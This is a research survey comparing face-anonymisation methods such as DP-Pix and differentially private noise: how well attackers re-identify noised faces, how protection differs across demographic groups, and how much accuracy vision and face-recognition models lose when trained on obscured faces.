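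The restoring network does not need training pictures from the same source as the faces it restores. For most methods, it still worked on CelebA after training only on computer-generated faces. It did need to be trained on the right method with roughly the right settings. A network trained to undo a blur got worse as the strength of the blur moved away from the strength used in training. Keeping the settings secret could therefore make an attack harder, but if a publisher explains the noise to legitimate users, attackers can use that explanation too.

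Todt and colleagues think the proofs behind the differentially private methods may not address the real problem. The proof for Snow, for example, treats images as neighbours if they differ in one pixel, not if they show two different people. The attack can identify the person in the picture without recovering the exact value of a missing pixel, so it does not contradict the proof.

### Are some groups easier to identify?

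An average success rate can hide differences between groups of people. *FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in seven methods, including Snow with half the pixels grey, but not DP-Pix. It tested Snow on two datasets, of 800 and 600 people, each with equal numbers from each group.

When ArcFace compared each noised face with the clean photograph it came from, it accepted 42% of the pairs as matches, compared with about 83% for pairs of clean photographs of the same person. A simple classifier trained on embeddings from the unchanged ArcFace network identified 21% of the noised faces. This rose to 27% when the attacker already knew each person's sex and racial group, and so had only 100 people to choose from.

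These rates are lower than those in the other studies of Snow at the same setting. Reilly and Fan identified 75% of photographs of 40 people, and Todt and colleagues came close to the rate for clean images with 300 people. The difference is partly due to the number of people and probably also to the attack, since Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues neither retrained the network nor removed the grey pixels.

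The result of Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues for plain pixelisation suggests the same. They identified at most 4% of faces after reducing pictures of 224 × 224 pixels to a sixteenth of their resolution, which should leave the same 14 × 14 grid as in the FaceScrub test. In that test, McPherson and colleagues identified 57.6% of faces using a simpler network trained on pixelised faces. They also had about 115 training photographs per person, while Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues had at most 20.

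Which groups Snow protected less well depended on the attack and the dataset. When ArcFace compared pairs of photographs, Snow protected Black people less well than others in both datasets, and men less well than women. It also protected Asian men and women less well in one dataset. But when the attacker had to identify people within a known group, Snow gave less protection to White people in one dataset and to White and Indian men in the other.

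Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues called a method biased if its success rate for one group fell below a set fraction of its rate for another, and they tried fractions from 80% to 98%. At 98%, a method that protected 73% of one group and 71% of another would count as biased. The larger dataset has about 500 test photographs per group, so each rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

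They found a clearer difference in face detection, which comes before recognition in most systems. The detector they used missed the noised faces of Black men disproportionately often in both datasets. These misses might protect some people from an automatic search, but they would also make the published pictures less useful for any system that has to find faces before it can learn from them.

### How far do tests with 40 people generalise?

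The AT&T results show that DP-Pix with a small m does not reliably hide people. A publisher cannot use these results to choose a safe ε for another dataset, because several things change between datasets, and not all of them shift the risk in the same direction.

A larger gallery makes identification harder, because more people look alike. Hanisch and colleagues found that accuracy rose for most methods as they reduced the number of people from 1,000 to 3, and that it rose by more than the better odds of guessing could explain. For groups of between 15 and 500 people, choosing those who were easiest to tell apart raised average accuracy by more than ten percentage points over the best of ten random selections. A test with 40 people is therefore hard for an anonymisation method, but it is realistic, because an attacker who knows where and when someone took a photograph may have fewer than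 40 candidates.

Most of the tests also assume that the person is in the gallery. An attacker searching for a stranger's face has to decide whether the best match is good enough, and will sometimes identify the wrong person. Identification rates from these tests do not show how often that would happen.

Fan's settings protect larger pictures less. In a face of 224 × 224 pixels, each block gets the same noise as in a smaller picture, but nearly five times as many blocks cover the face. At ε = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise averaged over the same part of the face falls from 45 to about 20. That is slightly less noise than in Fan's test at ε = 1, where the network identified 77.5% of the photographs. To keep the protection the same, the publisher would have to increase m or the block size along with the resolution.

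Fan's attacker was also weak by current standards. Fan trained the network from scratch on eight noised photographs of each person. Hanisch and colleagues' retrained recogniser had learned from photographs of thousands of other people, and it identified at least 30% of the DP-Pix photographs from among 1,000 people. The settings were different, so the two results do not show how much the better recogniser contributed, but there is little reason to treat Fan's rates as an upper limit.

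These studies score each noised photograph separately, but an attacker can combine the photographs that a training set labels as the same person. In the example with Anna and Ben, an attacker with one photograph at ε = 0.1 chose correctly about 72% of the time. With ten noised photographs known to be of the same person, and originals that differ as much as before, the chance of a correct choice rises to about 97%.

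## How much do models for other tasks lose when faces are noised?

Models that detect pedestrians, recognise objects or estimate people's poses usually lose little accuracy when trained on images with obscured faces, because these tasks don't require identifying anyone. The loss grows with the share of the image that faces fill, and it can be severe when the task depends on the face. Most of the evidence comes from blurred, pixelised or blacked-out faces, because few researchers have trained these models on faces with random noise.

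### Meta's tests with DP-Pix

The largest test that includes noise is *Privacy Blur*, which Mahloujifar and colleagues published in December 2025. They ran a face detector over several standard training sets and made four altered versions of each: one with the faces blurred, one with each face filled with its average colour, one with the faces altered by DP-Pix with a 4 × 4 grid and Gaussian noise, and one with the faces covered by black boxes. They then trained a new model on each version and on the original.

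The table shows four of their tasks. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the score is the share of them that the model's first answer gets right. MetaCLIP learns from 2.1 billion captioned web images and then sorts photographs into categories without further training (zero-shot classification). Segmentation outlines the objects in a picture, and dense pose estimation matches each pixel of a person to a point on the surface of a body. Both are scored by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

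| Faces in the training data | ImageNet | MetaCLIP, ImageNet categories | MetaCLIP, traffic signs | Segmentation | Dense pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.85 | 64.83 | 35.52 | 35.2 | 63.5 |
| Blurred | 74.98 | 64.35 | 38.98 | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| One average colour | 75.36 | 64.83 | 35.50 | 34.6 | 61.2 |
| DP-Pix | 75.33 | 64.67 | 37.30 | 34.6 | 61.4 |
| Black box | 75.09 | 64.38 | 32.94 | 34.4 | 61.0 |

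DP-Pix lowered scores by about half a point on ImageNet and by 0.16 points for MetaCLIP on the same categories. Dense pose estimation lost 2.1 points, presumably because the model has to map the head along with the rest of the body.

Many of the differences between the methods are too small to interpret. Traffic signs have no faces, so the way Meta hid faces should hardly affect how well a model recognises the signs, yet the scores for that task range from 32.9 to 39.0. Most of that spread is probably chance variation between training runs. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of network as Meta's ImageNet model three times on each version of their data. Their standard error for clean faces implies that a single run typically lands 0.3 or 0.4 points from the average, so the 0.35-point gap between Meta's ImageNet scores for DP-Pix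 and blur could be chance.

Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that blurring preserves the most utility, followed by pixelisation, DP-Pix and then black boxes. Their dense pose scores fit this order, but on ImageNet the model trained on blurred faces had the lowest first-answer accuracy.

The black boxes remove everything inside the face region, so they also give a rough estimate of the loss from much heavier noise. That loss is about 0.8 points on ImageNet and 2.5 points in dense pose estimation. In dense pose estimation, DP-Pix kept 16 noisy squares of each face and lost only 0.4 points less than the black boxes. Heavy noise might still do more damage than a black box, because it adds a conspicuous random pattern to the picture, but Meta did not test that.

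### How much did the noise protect?

The noise in these tests (σ = 0.04, or about 10 grey levels) was less than a quarter of the noise in Fan's AT&T test at ε = 0.5, where a network still identified 44% of the photographs. Most of the protection in Meta's version comes from reducing the face to 16 squares. The drop in the models' performance is just as hard to attribute to the noise, because Mahloujifar and colleagues did not train a model on the same 4 × 4 grid without noise. The version with one average colour has no noise, but it also keeps less of the face.

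They did compare the two in their privacy tests, which used handwritten digits, house numbers and number plates because trying to recognise real people from obscured pictures would have violated those people's privacy.

In the first attack, called reversal, the attacker knows the exact program and settings the publisher used. The attacker starts with a random picture, obscures it with the same program, measures how far the result is from the published picture, and adjusts the starting picture to reduce the difference. After thousands of these steps, the attacker uses a model trained on clean digits to try to read the reconstruction. The second attack, called discrimination, is a parrot attack on labelled digits. The table shows the share of MNIST's handwritten digits read correctly.

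| Method | Read without an attack | Read after reversal | Read by a parrot attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (weaker setting) | 47.8% | 79.8% | 97.6% |
| Pixelisation, 4 × 4 | 23.5% | 23.4% | 83.5% |
| DP-Pix, 4 × 4 | 28.3% | 23.8% | 80.9% |
| Pixelisation, 2 × 2 | 14.7% | 14.7% | 51.2% |
| DP-Pix, 2 × 2 | 10.5% | 12.4% | 47.7% |

Reversal worked well against blur, raising the share of number-plate characters read correctly from 35% to 88%. It did nothing against pixelisation, because pixelising an already pixelised picture leaves it unchanged. The published picture is therefore itself a perfect solution, and the attacker has no reason to prefer the original. Pixelised pictures can still contain usable information, since the parrot attack read 83.5% of the same 4 × 4 digits.

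Adding the noise lowered the success rate of the parrot attack by about three percentage points, while going from 16 squares to four lowered it by about 32. The drops from noise were larger on house numbers, from 55% to 49% on a 4 × 4 grid and from 24% to 13% on a 2 × 2 grid. However, the 13% rate suggests that the attacker's classifier had trained badly, because always answering "1" would be right about 20% of the time on that test set.

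Results for digits are also a poor guide to faces. Choosing among ten digits is easier than choosing among thousands of people, but a colour picture of a face also gives an attacker skin tone, hair and lighting. McPherson and colleagues' network identified 96% of the AT&T portraits from 42 grey squares each. Meta's version leaves 48 colour values per face. The re-identification risk at these settings is unknown because there is no test on faces and there are no figures for the profile-based guarantee that Mahloujifar and colleagues propose.

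### How much of the picture do the faces fill?

ImageNet models lose little accuracy when faces are obscured, partly because most of the pictures show no faces. Yang and colleagues ran a face detector over 1.43 million ImageNet pictures, paid workers to correct its mistakes, and found at least one face in 17% of them. They then trained 15 kinds of network on the original pictures, on copies with blurred faces, and on copies with a plain grey patch over each face.

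All 15 networks did worse with obscured faces, so the loss is real, though small. Top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct category is among the model's first five guesses, fell by an average of 0.4 points with blur and 0.7 with patches. The loss was larger in the pictures with faces. If the whole loss from blur came from the 17% of pictures that have them, accuracy on those pictures fell by a little over two points.

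The loss also varied by category. Top-5 accuracy fell by 0.3 points in categories where the blur covered less than 1% of the picture on average, and by 4.0 points in those where it covered at least 8%. The categories that lost most included objects that people hold or wear at the face. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points for masks, where faces cover about 25% of the object's area on average, and by 8.9 points for harmonicas, where they cover about 29%. Yang and colleagues found that the loss correlated about as strongly with the blurred share of the picture (0.44) as with the covered share of the object (0.46). The two shares are hard to separate, because a photograph of someone playing a harmonica is often a close-up.

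Some large changes in accuracy had little to do with faces. Top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most pictures of either breed show no people. The breeds look so alike that a network's choice between them is nearly arbitrary, and the networks trained on blurred pictures happened to choose huskies more often. The changes disappeared in top-5 accuracy.

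In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) compared street scenes photographed from cars (Cityscapes and BDD100K) with everyday snapshots in which people often face the camera (COCO). They obscured people in the training pictures only and tested the models on unaltered ones. The scores below are average precision for outlining people in the two street datasets and for locating body joints and facial points in COCO.

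| Dataset | People with a detected face | Clean | Faces blurred | Whole bodies blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 7% | 32.0 | 31.7 | 0.5 |
| Cityscapes | 25% | 35.0 | 34.9 | 2.1 |
| COCO | 64% | 65.2 | 53.5 | 4.4 |

Most faces in the street scenes are tiny or turned away, and blurring them made no significant difference. In COCO, blurring faces lowered the model's score by 11.7 points. The tasks differed between the two datasets, but Hukkelås and Lindseth saw a similar drop when they trained a model to outline objects in COCO, so they attribute the loss mainly to the photographs rather than the task.

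Image generators show the same contrast. *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023) blurred the faces in the training data of OASIS, which generates images from maps of labelled regions. A score for how well the images matched their maps fell by 5.0 points on a version of COCO but by only 0.4 on Cityscapes. *DataComp* (2023), a paper on a very large collection of web images, found that blurring faces had a negligible effect and notes that most of the images contain no faces.

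Blurring whole bodies left the models almost unable to find people, which matters only if the task is to find people. When Hukkelås and Lindseth removed people from the objects to outline in Cityscapes, models trained on obscured bodies outlined cars, buses, trucks, trains and motorcycles as well as before. They did worse on bicycles and their riders, which often overlap with the obscured bodies.

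### When a model learns to look for the obscured patch

Losing the face accounts for only part of the damage in COCO. The model also became worse at finding people, and its score for drawing boxes around them fell from 55.7 to 50.3. Hukkelås and Lindseth think it had learned to treat a blurred patch as a sign of a person, and the clean test photographs contain no such patches.

*Safe Fakes* (Klomp, van Rijn and colleagues, 2021) found an extreme case of this. The team obscured every face in the training part of WIDER FACE, a face-detection dataset, trained detectors on the result, and tested them on clear faces. A detector has to locate faces but doesn't need to identify them. The table shows average precision after a short and a long training run.

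| Faces in the training data | 7,500 steps | 60,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85 | 91 |
| Pixelised | 21 | 18 |
| Blurred | 25 | 16 |
| Whole picture blurred | 66 | 82 |
| Artificial faces (DeepPrivacy) | 83 | 88 |

Klomp and colleagues explain that a detector trained on blurred faces learns to find blurred boxes. More training made these detectors worse, as one would expect if they were getting better at finding the boxes instead of faces. Even stronger evidence comes from blurring the whole picture, which also obscures every face but doesn't mark where the faces are. A detector trained this way reached 82, compared with 16 when only the faces were blurred. The whole-picture blur was somewhat weaker, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

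DP-Pix turns a face into a conspicuous patch of coloured squares, so a detector trained on such faces would probably fail on clear ones too. These studies did not test this possibility.

How much a model loses depends on the pictures it is used on after training. Yang and colleagues obscured faces in both their training and test pictures, as in a setting with matched noise, so their networks could not be misled by a difference between the two. Meta tested MetaCLIP on unaltered pictures. Mahloujifar and colleagues do not say whether they obscured faces in the test pictures for dense pose estimation. If they did, that could partly explain why blurring faces in COCO lowered their score by 1.8 points but lowered Hukkelås and Lindseth's by 11.7 in a related task.

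A model can also recover if it sees clear faces later in its training. Yang and colleagues took networks trained on obscured ImageNet pictures and trained them further on 5,000 clear portraits from CelebA, to recognise attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. Some networks did up to five points worse than those that had started with clear ImageNet pictures, and others did better. Yang and colleagues think the likely reason is that the first stage teaches general visual features and the second teaches faces. This helps only developers who have clear portraits they are allowed to use.

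### Tasks that need something from the face

Obscuring the face changes much more of a portrait than of a street scene, because the face fills most of a portrait. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026) studied programs that search a collection for pictures similar to a given one. The study was motivated by a system that police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg use to compare identity documents. A model trained on clear CelebA portraits first ranked the other clear portraits by similarity. Chen and colleagues then obscured the faces in the collection and scored how well the model still found the top 5% of its earlier results. It scored 73 out of 100 with pixelised faces, 67 with blurred faces and 31 with masked ones. On scanned documents, the score was 85 with a quarter of the text regions blurred and 51 with all of them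 blurred.

Models trained only on obscured portraits scored much lower, at 45, 24 and 10. But this test favours the original model, because the others had to match its rankings. Classifying gender is a fairer comparison. On blurred portraits, a simple classifier was right 93.4% of the time with embeddings from a model trained on blurred faces, against 89.9% with the original model. With masked faces, the original model did better, at 85.5% against 82.8%. Both figures are high with the face hidden, so hair, clothing and background must reveal a lot about gender.

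Models that recognize expressions can't use the rest of the image as a substitute for the face. In *Facial Expression Recognition with Controlled Privacy Preservation and Feature Compensation* (2024), researchers blurred videos of actors expressing emotions. One blur setting left expression accuracy at 78% but identity leakage at 89%. Another cut leakage to 2% and expression accuracy to 21%, only slightly better than guessing among six emotions.

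Croft and colleagues generated faces with differentially private noise and tested whether an existing classifier could recognise six expressions in them. At equal identification rates, the classifier generally did better on these faces than on k-same averages. But the generator receives the expression without noise, so the test measures how well it produces a requested expression, not whether an expression survives noise.

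Maris, Matsuda and Yasumoto (2023), in *Differentially Private Cross-camera Person Re-identification*, trained attribute classifiers on noised faces from FairFace, a set of photographs labelled by gender, age group and ethnicity. They averaged each picture over 4 × 4 blocks, reduced the number of colours and added Laplace noise. Their privacy guarantee is meant to cover any two pictures, and their formula gives a sensitivity of 1,075,648.

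| Training and test pictures | Gender | Age group | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.8% | 43.3% | 46.1% |
| Blocks and fewer colours, no noise | 76.9% | 39.7% | 42.4% |
| With noise, ε = 1,000,000 | 67.0% | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| With noise, ε = 1,000 | 65.7% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| With noise, ε = 0.001 | 66.0% | 31.6% | 31.8% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 11.1% | 14.3% |

The noise appears to reduce accuracy much more than the blocks and the missing colours do, but the last noised row cannot be right. At ε = 0.001 the noise scale would be about a billion grey levels, and every pixel would come out black or white practically at random. The guarantee would then limit any classifier to e^0.001 times the accuracy of the best guess made without looking at the picture. For gender that is barely more than 50%, well below the reported 66%. Maris and colleagues attribute the plateau to an earlier observation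 that all small values of ε have similar effects, but that would only explain a plateau at the level of guessing, and this one is far above it.

Their results for pedestrians have the same problem. At ε = 0.001, a search model still ranked the right person first in 78.6% of cases. Either the program added far less noise than the formula requires, or the models received information that had no noise added to it. The classifiers did about as well on the noised faces as on faces that Maris and colleagues had only pixelised into 32 × 32 blocks, where they got 66.9% of genders right. The experiment suggests that noise can remove much of what a model needs to judge gender, age or ethnicity, but the results can't be used to predict accuracy at a given ε.

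## How well does a face recogniser learn from noised faces?

A face recogniser has to learn from the same features that the noise is meant to hide, whereas a pedestrian detector can do without faces. How well the recogniser learns depends on the images it is later used on. If they have the same kind of noise as the training images, it can adapt to the noise. But someone who downloads a public dataset usually wants a recogniser for ordinary photographs, which then has to learn to recognise clean faces from noised ones.

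### Training and testing on noised faces

Chamikara and colleagues ran an early test of matched noise on only five people, the politicians with at least 100 photographs each in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Their PEEP method adds Laplace noise to eigenface coefficients. They trained a small network to name the people in 70% of the 1,140 pictures and tested it on the other 30%, with noise on both sets. At ε = 8 per coefficient it was right 79% of the time, compared with 85% without noise. But 530 of the pictures show George W. Bush, so always answering "Bush" would be right 46% of the time.

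The results improved with more coefficients, especially from 10 to 20. However, each coefficient has its own ε of 8, so that step also doubles ε for two different faces, from 80 to 160. Some of the improvement therefore came from a weaker privacy guarantee.

Naming one of five known people is also much easier than comparing strangers, which is what a recogniser normally has to do. The standard benchmarks for this consist of pairs of photographs, half showing the same person and half showing different people, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. LFW uses news photographs. AgeDB-30 and CALFW pair photographs taken many years apart, and CPLFW pairs photographs taken from different angles.

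Cao and colleagues used these benchmarks to compare their LDP-Slicing method, which flips bits in each pixel, with PEEP and with DCTDP, which adds noise to frequency coefficients. Their baseline for all three was an ArcFace recogniser trained on clean faces from MS1MV2, a collection of several million photographs. They used the same training photographs for LDP-Slicing, but took the figures for PEEP and DCTDP from an earlier comparison by DCTDP's developers, who trained on VGGFace2, which has 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 people. The developers' own clean recogniser is therefore the fairer baseline for PEEP and DCTDP.

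| Recogniser | Training photographs | Stated ε | LFW | AgeDB-30 | CALFW | CPLFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ArcFace | MS1MV2 | No noise | 99.77% | 97.88% | 96.05% | 92.77% |
| LDP-Slicing | MS1MV2 | 20 per pixel | 99.75% | 96.68% | 96.02% | 91.08% |
| Clean ArcFace | VGGFace2 | No noise | 99.60% | 95.88% | 94.16% | 92.68% |
| DCTDP | VGGFace2 | 0.5 on average per coefficient | 99.48% | 94.37% | 93.47% | 90.60% |
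| PEEP | VGGFace2 | 5 per coefficient | 98.41% | 87.47% | 90.06% | 79.58% |

The choice of baseline matters most on AgeDB-30. Compared with the clean recogniser trained on MS1MV2, DCTDP seems to lose 3.5 percentage points, about three times as much as LDP-Slicing. Compared with the one trained on VGGFace2, it loses 1.5 points and LDP-Slicing loses 1.2. On CPLFW, DCTDP loses 2.1 points and LDP-Slicing loses 1.7. The two methods therefore do about equally well with matched noise, although LDP-Slicing has the smaller privacy budget. Cao and colleagues convert DCTDP's ε to 94.5 per pixel, 4.7 times their own.

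PEEP lost 13.1 points on CPLFW. The noise may not be the only cause, because eigenfaces describe a face poorly when it is turned to the side. There is no result for eigenfaces without noise, so the two effects can't be separated.

LFW is too easy to show much of this damage. PEEP's 98.4% there is close to the clean result, but DCTDP's developers also tested the recognisers on IJB-C, a larger benchmark, at a false accept rate of 0.01%. The true accept rate was 93.3% for the clean recogniser, 91.2% for DCTDP and 6.0% for PEEP. A recogniser can therefore do well on LFW and still miss nearly all genuine pairs when false matches have to be rare. LDP-Slicing may have a similar weakness, since its accuracy in Cao and colleagues' tests was at most 70.6% on VGGFace2 and 84.9% on CelebA at any budget. Without clean results on the same tests, one can't tell how much of the error is due to the noise.

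LDP-Slicing also had the advantage of starting with a network that had already been trained, probably on clean faces. Cao and colleagues then trained it for 24 passes over the noised ones. Their result shows that a recogniser can adapt to this noise, but not that it could learn everything from noised faces. DCTDP provides better evidence of that because its developers trained their network from scratch, though with a far larger privacy budget per pixel.

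### What happens with smaller budgets

LDP-Slicing's accuracy barely changes over a wide range of budgets and then drops steeply. The most valuable bit in each pixel is the top bit of its luma value, so the table includes how often that bit flips.

| ε per pixel | ε for two different faces | Top luma bit flips | LFW | CPLFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 727,552 | 0.01% | 99.77% | 92.07% |
| 20 | 250,880 | 4.2% | 99.75% | 91.08% |
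| 12 | 150,528 | 13.3% | 99.30% | 88.70% |
| 5.2 | 65,229 | 30.7% | 89.31% | 71.30% |
| 2.4 | 30,106 | 40.7% | 53.62% | 51.85% |
| 1 | 12,544 | 46.1% | 52.88% | 51.45% |

At ε = 1 the recogniser does little better than guessing, so the noised faces are useless for training it. An attacker may still be able to tell whose face was noised. Suppose the attacker has the original portraits of Anna and Ben and wants to know which of them a publisher noised. If the top luma bits of the two portraits differ in only a tenth of the 12,544 pixels when the noise is added, the attacker can compare those 1,254 bits with the noised picture. Each bit matches the right portrait 53.9% of the time, so choosing the portrait that matches more of them is right about 99.7% of the time.

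Noise on separate pixels can ruin face images as training data at levels far too low to hide which photograph a publisher used, because the attacker's task is much easier than the recogniser's. The attacker compares the noised picture, pixel by pixel, with the exact photograph it came from. The recogniser has to find what two different photographs of one person have in common when the pose, light and expression have all changed.

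The results near 50% may partly reflect training that failed. Cao and colleagues had to limit gradient size at small budgets to keep training working. DCTDP's developers also added Laplace noise directly to the pixels, with an average ε of 0.5 for each of the three colour values, or 1.5 per pixel. Their recogniser still reached 84.8% on LFW and 63.1% on CPLFW. Unlike LDP-Slicing, it had learned which parts of the picture should get the most budget.

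They took this experiment as evidence that frequency coefficients are a better place for the noise than pixels, but it also changed the strength of the guarantee. DCTDP reached 99.5% on LFW with the same average ε, but it describes the face with 63 times as many numbers, so its total budget was 63 times as large.

Accuracy also depends on how a method divides a fixed budget. When Cao and colleagues split the default budget of 20 equally among all 24 bits of a pixel, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 86.7% on CPLFW and from 96.7% to 89.8% on AgeDB-30. The guarantee per pixel was the same in both cases, so ε alone does not determine how useful the pictures are for training.

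### Can noise hide everything except identity?

A recogniser that works well with matched noise is also a successful parrot attack. Matched noise could still be useful if the publisher only wants to hide attributes other than identity, such as age or gender.

In *Differential Privacy and K-anonymity for Pedestrian Image Data*, Maris, Matsuda and Yasumoto (2025) adapt two privacy definitions to images so that cities can follow the flow of pedestrians from one camera to the next without keeping revealing pictures of them. The definitions are differential privacy and k-anonymity, which requires each record to look the same as those of at least k − 1 other people. They conclude that both approaches can make the pictures significantly less sensitive while keeping "decent utility" for such applications.

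In their 2023 study, Maris and colleagues tested the differentially private version on Market-1501, a collection of pedestrian pictures from several cameras. They trained two kinds of search model on noised pictures and tested them on noised pictures of other people. The ordinary model compares a query with each picture in the gallery. The other compares it with each person's centroid, the average of the embeddings of all their gallery pictures. The figures below are for pictures averaged over 2 × 2 blocks and reduced to fewer colours. The last column is for a separate classifier, also trained on noised pictures.

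| ε | Right person first, ordinary model | Right person first, centroid model | Gender right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% | 97.7% | 78.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 68.2% | 93.2% | 65.5% |
| 1,000 | 38.4% | 78.4% | 64.0% |

The ε column is unreliable for the same reason as in the FairFace tests, but the models within each row are still comparable because they used the same kind of noise.

The centroid model held up much better. Part of its advantage is that it chooses among people instead of individual pictures, and it was already ahead without noise. But its lead grew from 7 points to 40 as the noise increased, as expected if averaging cancels some of the noise's effect. An attacker can average each person's labelled pictures in a training set in the same way.

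The noise hides gender only from people who don't have a gallery of faces whose gender they know. Anyone who has one can search it for the person in a noised image and look up their gender. At ε = 1,000, this would be right at least 78% of the time with the centroid model, compared with 64% for the classifier. Judged by the classifier alone, the noise seems to hide gender better than identity, since always answering "man" would be right 57% of the time.

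### Publishing faces to train ordinary recognisers

Matched noise is inconvenient for a public dataset, because everyone who uses the finished recogniser has to add noise to their photographs too. *Private Face Recognition Training Dataset Publication via Identity-Decoupled and Geometry-Preserving Face Distillation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies recognisers that have to work on photographs without added noise. In its scenario, a publisher has private photographs of a kind that is rare in public collections, such as surveillance pictures, and releases protected substitutes for them. A developer then adds the substitutes to public photographs and trains a recogniser on the combined set in the usual way.

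The experiments use four sets of photographs: one with large age differences between pictures of the same person, one of low-quality surveillance pictures, one of faces turned far to the side, and one that mixes visible-light and near-infrared pictures. For each set, the publisher has 50 photographs of each of 150 people and releases 1,500 substitutes, in 150 classes of ten. The public photographs are those in CASIA-WebFace, so the substitutes add only 0.3% more pictures and 1.4% more identities.

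Chen and colleagues tested the recognisers on people who were not in the private set. Scores on the age and infrared tests are verification accuracy, while scores on the surveillance and turned-face tests are the true accept rate at a false accept rate of 0.1%. The average mixes these two measures, so it is only a rough summary.

| Added to the public photographs | Age | Surveillance | Turned faces | Infrared | Average |
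|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.02 | 89.75 | 88.97 | 95.00 | 89.69 |
| Clean private photographs | 92.13 | 93.81 | 89.72 | 97.48 | 93.29 |
| Metric-DP | 86.22 | 89.72 | 88.17 | 94.88 | 89.75 |
| DP-LoRA | 85.62 | 91.41 | 83.98 | 92.35 | 88.34 |
| Replaced faces (G²Face) | 88.15 | 92.05 | 88.30 | 95.30 | 90.95 |
| Private Face Distillation | 88.42 | 93.69 | 89.09 | 95.43 | 91.66 |

Adding the clean private photographs raised the recogniser's average score by 3.6 points over the public photographs alone, so they contained useful information. The two differentially private methods, Metric-DP and DP-LoRA, lost nearly all of this benefit. Metric-DP raised the average by only 0.06 points. It helped with age differences but made the recogniser slightly worse in the other three cases. DP-LoRA lowered the average by 1.35 points. It helped with age and surveillance, but lowered the score by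 2.65 points for infrared and by 5 points for turned faces.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much, such as Metric-DP's loss of 0.03 points on surveillance pictures, which could easily be chance. A drop of five points is harder to dismiss, especially from such a small addition to the training set.

The baseline recogniser had only its first training, on the public photographs, while the others had a further round with the added pictures. That extra round could itself have changed the scores, so the protected pictures may not have caused the whole drop. A better control would be to train the baseline for just as long as the others, on the public photographs alone. The differences between the protected sets are more reliable, because those recognisers all had the extra round.

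### What Metric-DP and DP-LoRA do

Neither result directly tests Laplace noise on pixels. DP-LoRA comes from work on fine-tuning diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to do this by training a small number of extra weights and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The privacy protection applies to that training, and the publisher then releases faces from the generator instead of altered photographs. Poor results can therefore come from a generator that has learned too little from 150 people, as well as from too much noise in the pictures.

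Metric-DP comes from the 2026 work that Chen and colleagues credit with proposing this way of publishing face datasets. It is meant to provide provable privacy and make identities indistinguishable. Its name suggests a form of metric privacy, in which the guarantee weakens as the distance between inputs grows. Chen and colleagues do not explain where Metric-DP adds its noise, so a publisher can't use its score to predict how DP-Pix would perform. They also don't report ε for either method, and a different ε could change both the privacy and the scores.

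The two results show that a face dataset can be labelled differentially private and still not be worth adding to the training data. For three of the four kinds of photographs, a developer would have done as well or better without the Metric-DP pictures.

### How Private Face Distillation works

Chen and colleagues call the conflict between hiding and learning identity a paradox, but they argue that a recogniser needs only pictures in which each class is consistent, different classes are distinct, and the similarities between classes are realistic. It does not need to learn about the particular people in the private photographs, so an invented person could serve just as well as Anna, provided the invented people resemble one another as real people do.

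Private Face Distillation tries to create such people by rotating embeddings. The publisher starts with a recogniser trained on public photographs and computes an embedding for every private photograph, scaled to length one. If E is the embedding of a photograph, the new embedding is ME, where M is a rotation:

$$M=\exp(A-A^{T}),\qquad (ME_1)^{T}(ME_2)=E_1^{T}E_2$$

Training adjusts the matrix A, and the formula on the left turns any A into a rotation. Rotating two embeddings together doesn't change their cosine similarity, as the formula on the right shows. In two dimensions, suppose Anna's embedding points at 10° and Ben's at 70°. Rotating both by 90° moves them to 100° and 160°. They are still 60° apart, but each is now at a right angle to its original, so its cosine similarity to that original is zero. If the number of dimensions is even, a single rotation can turn every face's embedding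 to a right angle with its original.

The publisher trains the network and the rotation together. The network has to treat the original and rotated versions of the 150 people as 300 different classes. One penalty applies whenever a rotated embedding points too nearly in the same direction as its original, or in the opposite direction. A second penalty keeps the network's internal reference point for each rotated class close to the rotated reference point of the original class.

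The publisher then turns the rotated embeddings into pictures. A clustering program first summarises each person's rotated embeddings as ten typical ones, called prototypes. The publisher starts with 1,500 pictures of random noise, one for each prototype, and repeatedly changes each picture's pixels to bring its embedding closer to its prototype. This noise is only a starting point and gives no privacy guarantee.

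Each picture has to match its own prototype and also have the right similarity to the other 1,499. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and prototype j, and Tᵢⱼ is the similarity between prototypes i and j, the publisher reduces

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i|S_{ii}-T_{ii}|+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}|S_{ij}-T_{ij}|$$

where n = 1,500. The two sums are averaged separately because the second has about 2.2 million terms and would otherwise swamp the first. Two further conditions require the network to assign each picture to the right class and to process it with internal statistics like those of real photographs.

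The resulting images look abstract and hardly resemble photographs of faces. The publisher gives the classes arbitrary labels, releases the images, and can then delete the rotation and the adapted network.

This was the only method in the comparison that beat training on the public photographs alone in all four cases. It kept 97% of the benefit of the clean private photographs for surveillance pictures, 48% for age differences, and only about 17% for turned faces and infrared. For turned faces, the clean photographs added just 0.75 points, so there was little benefit to keep.

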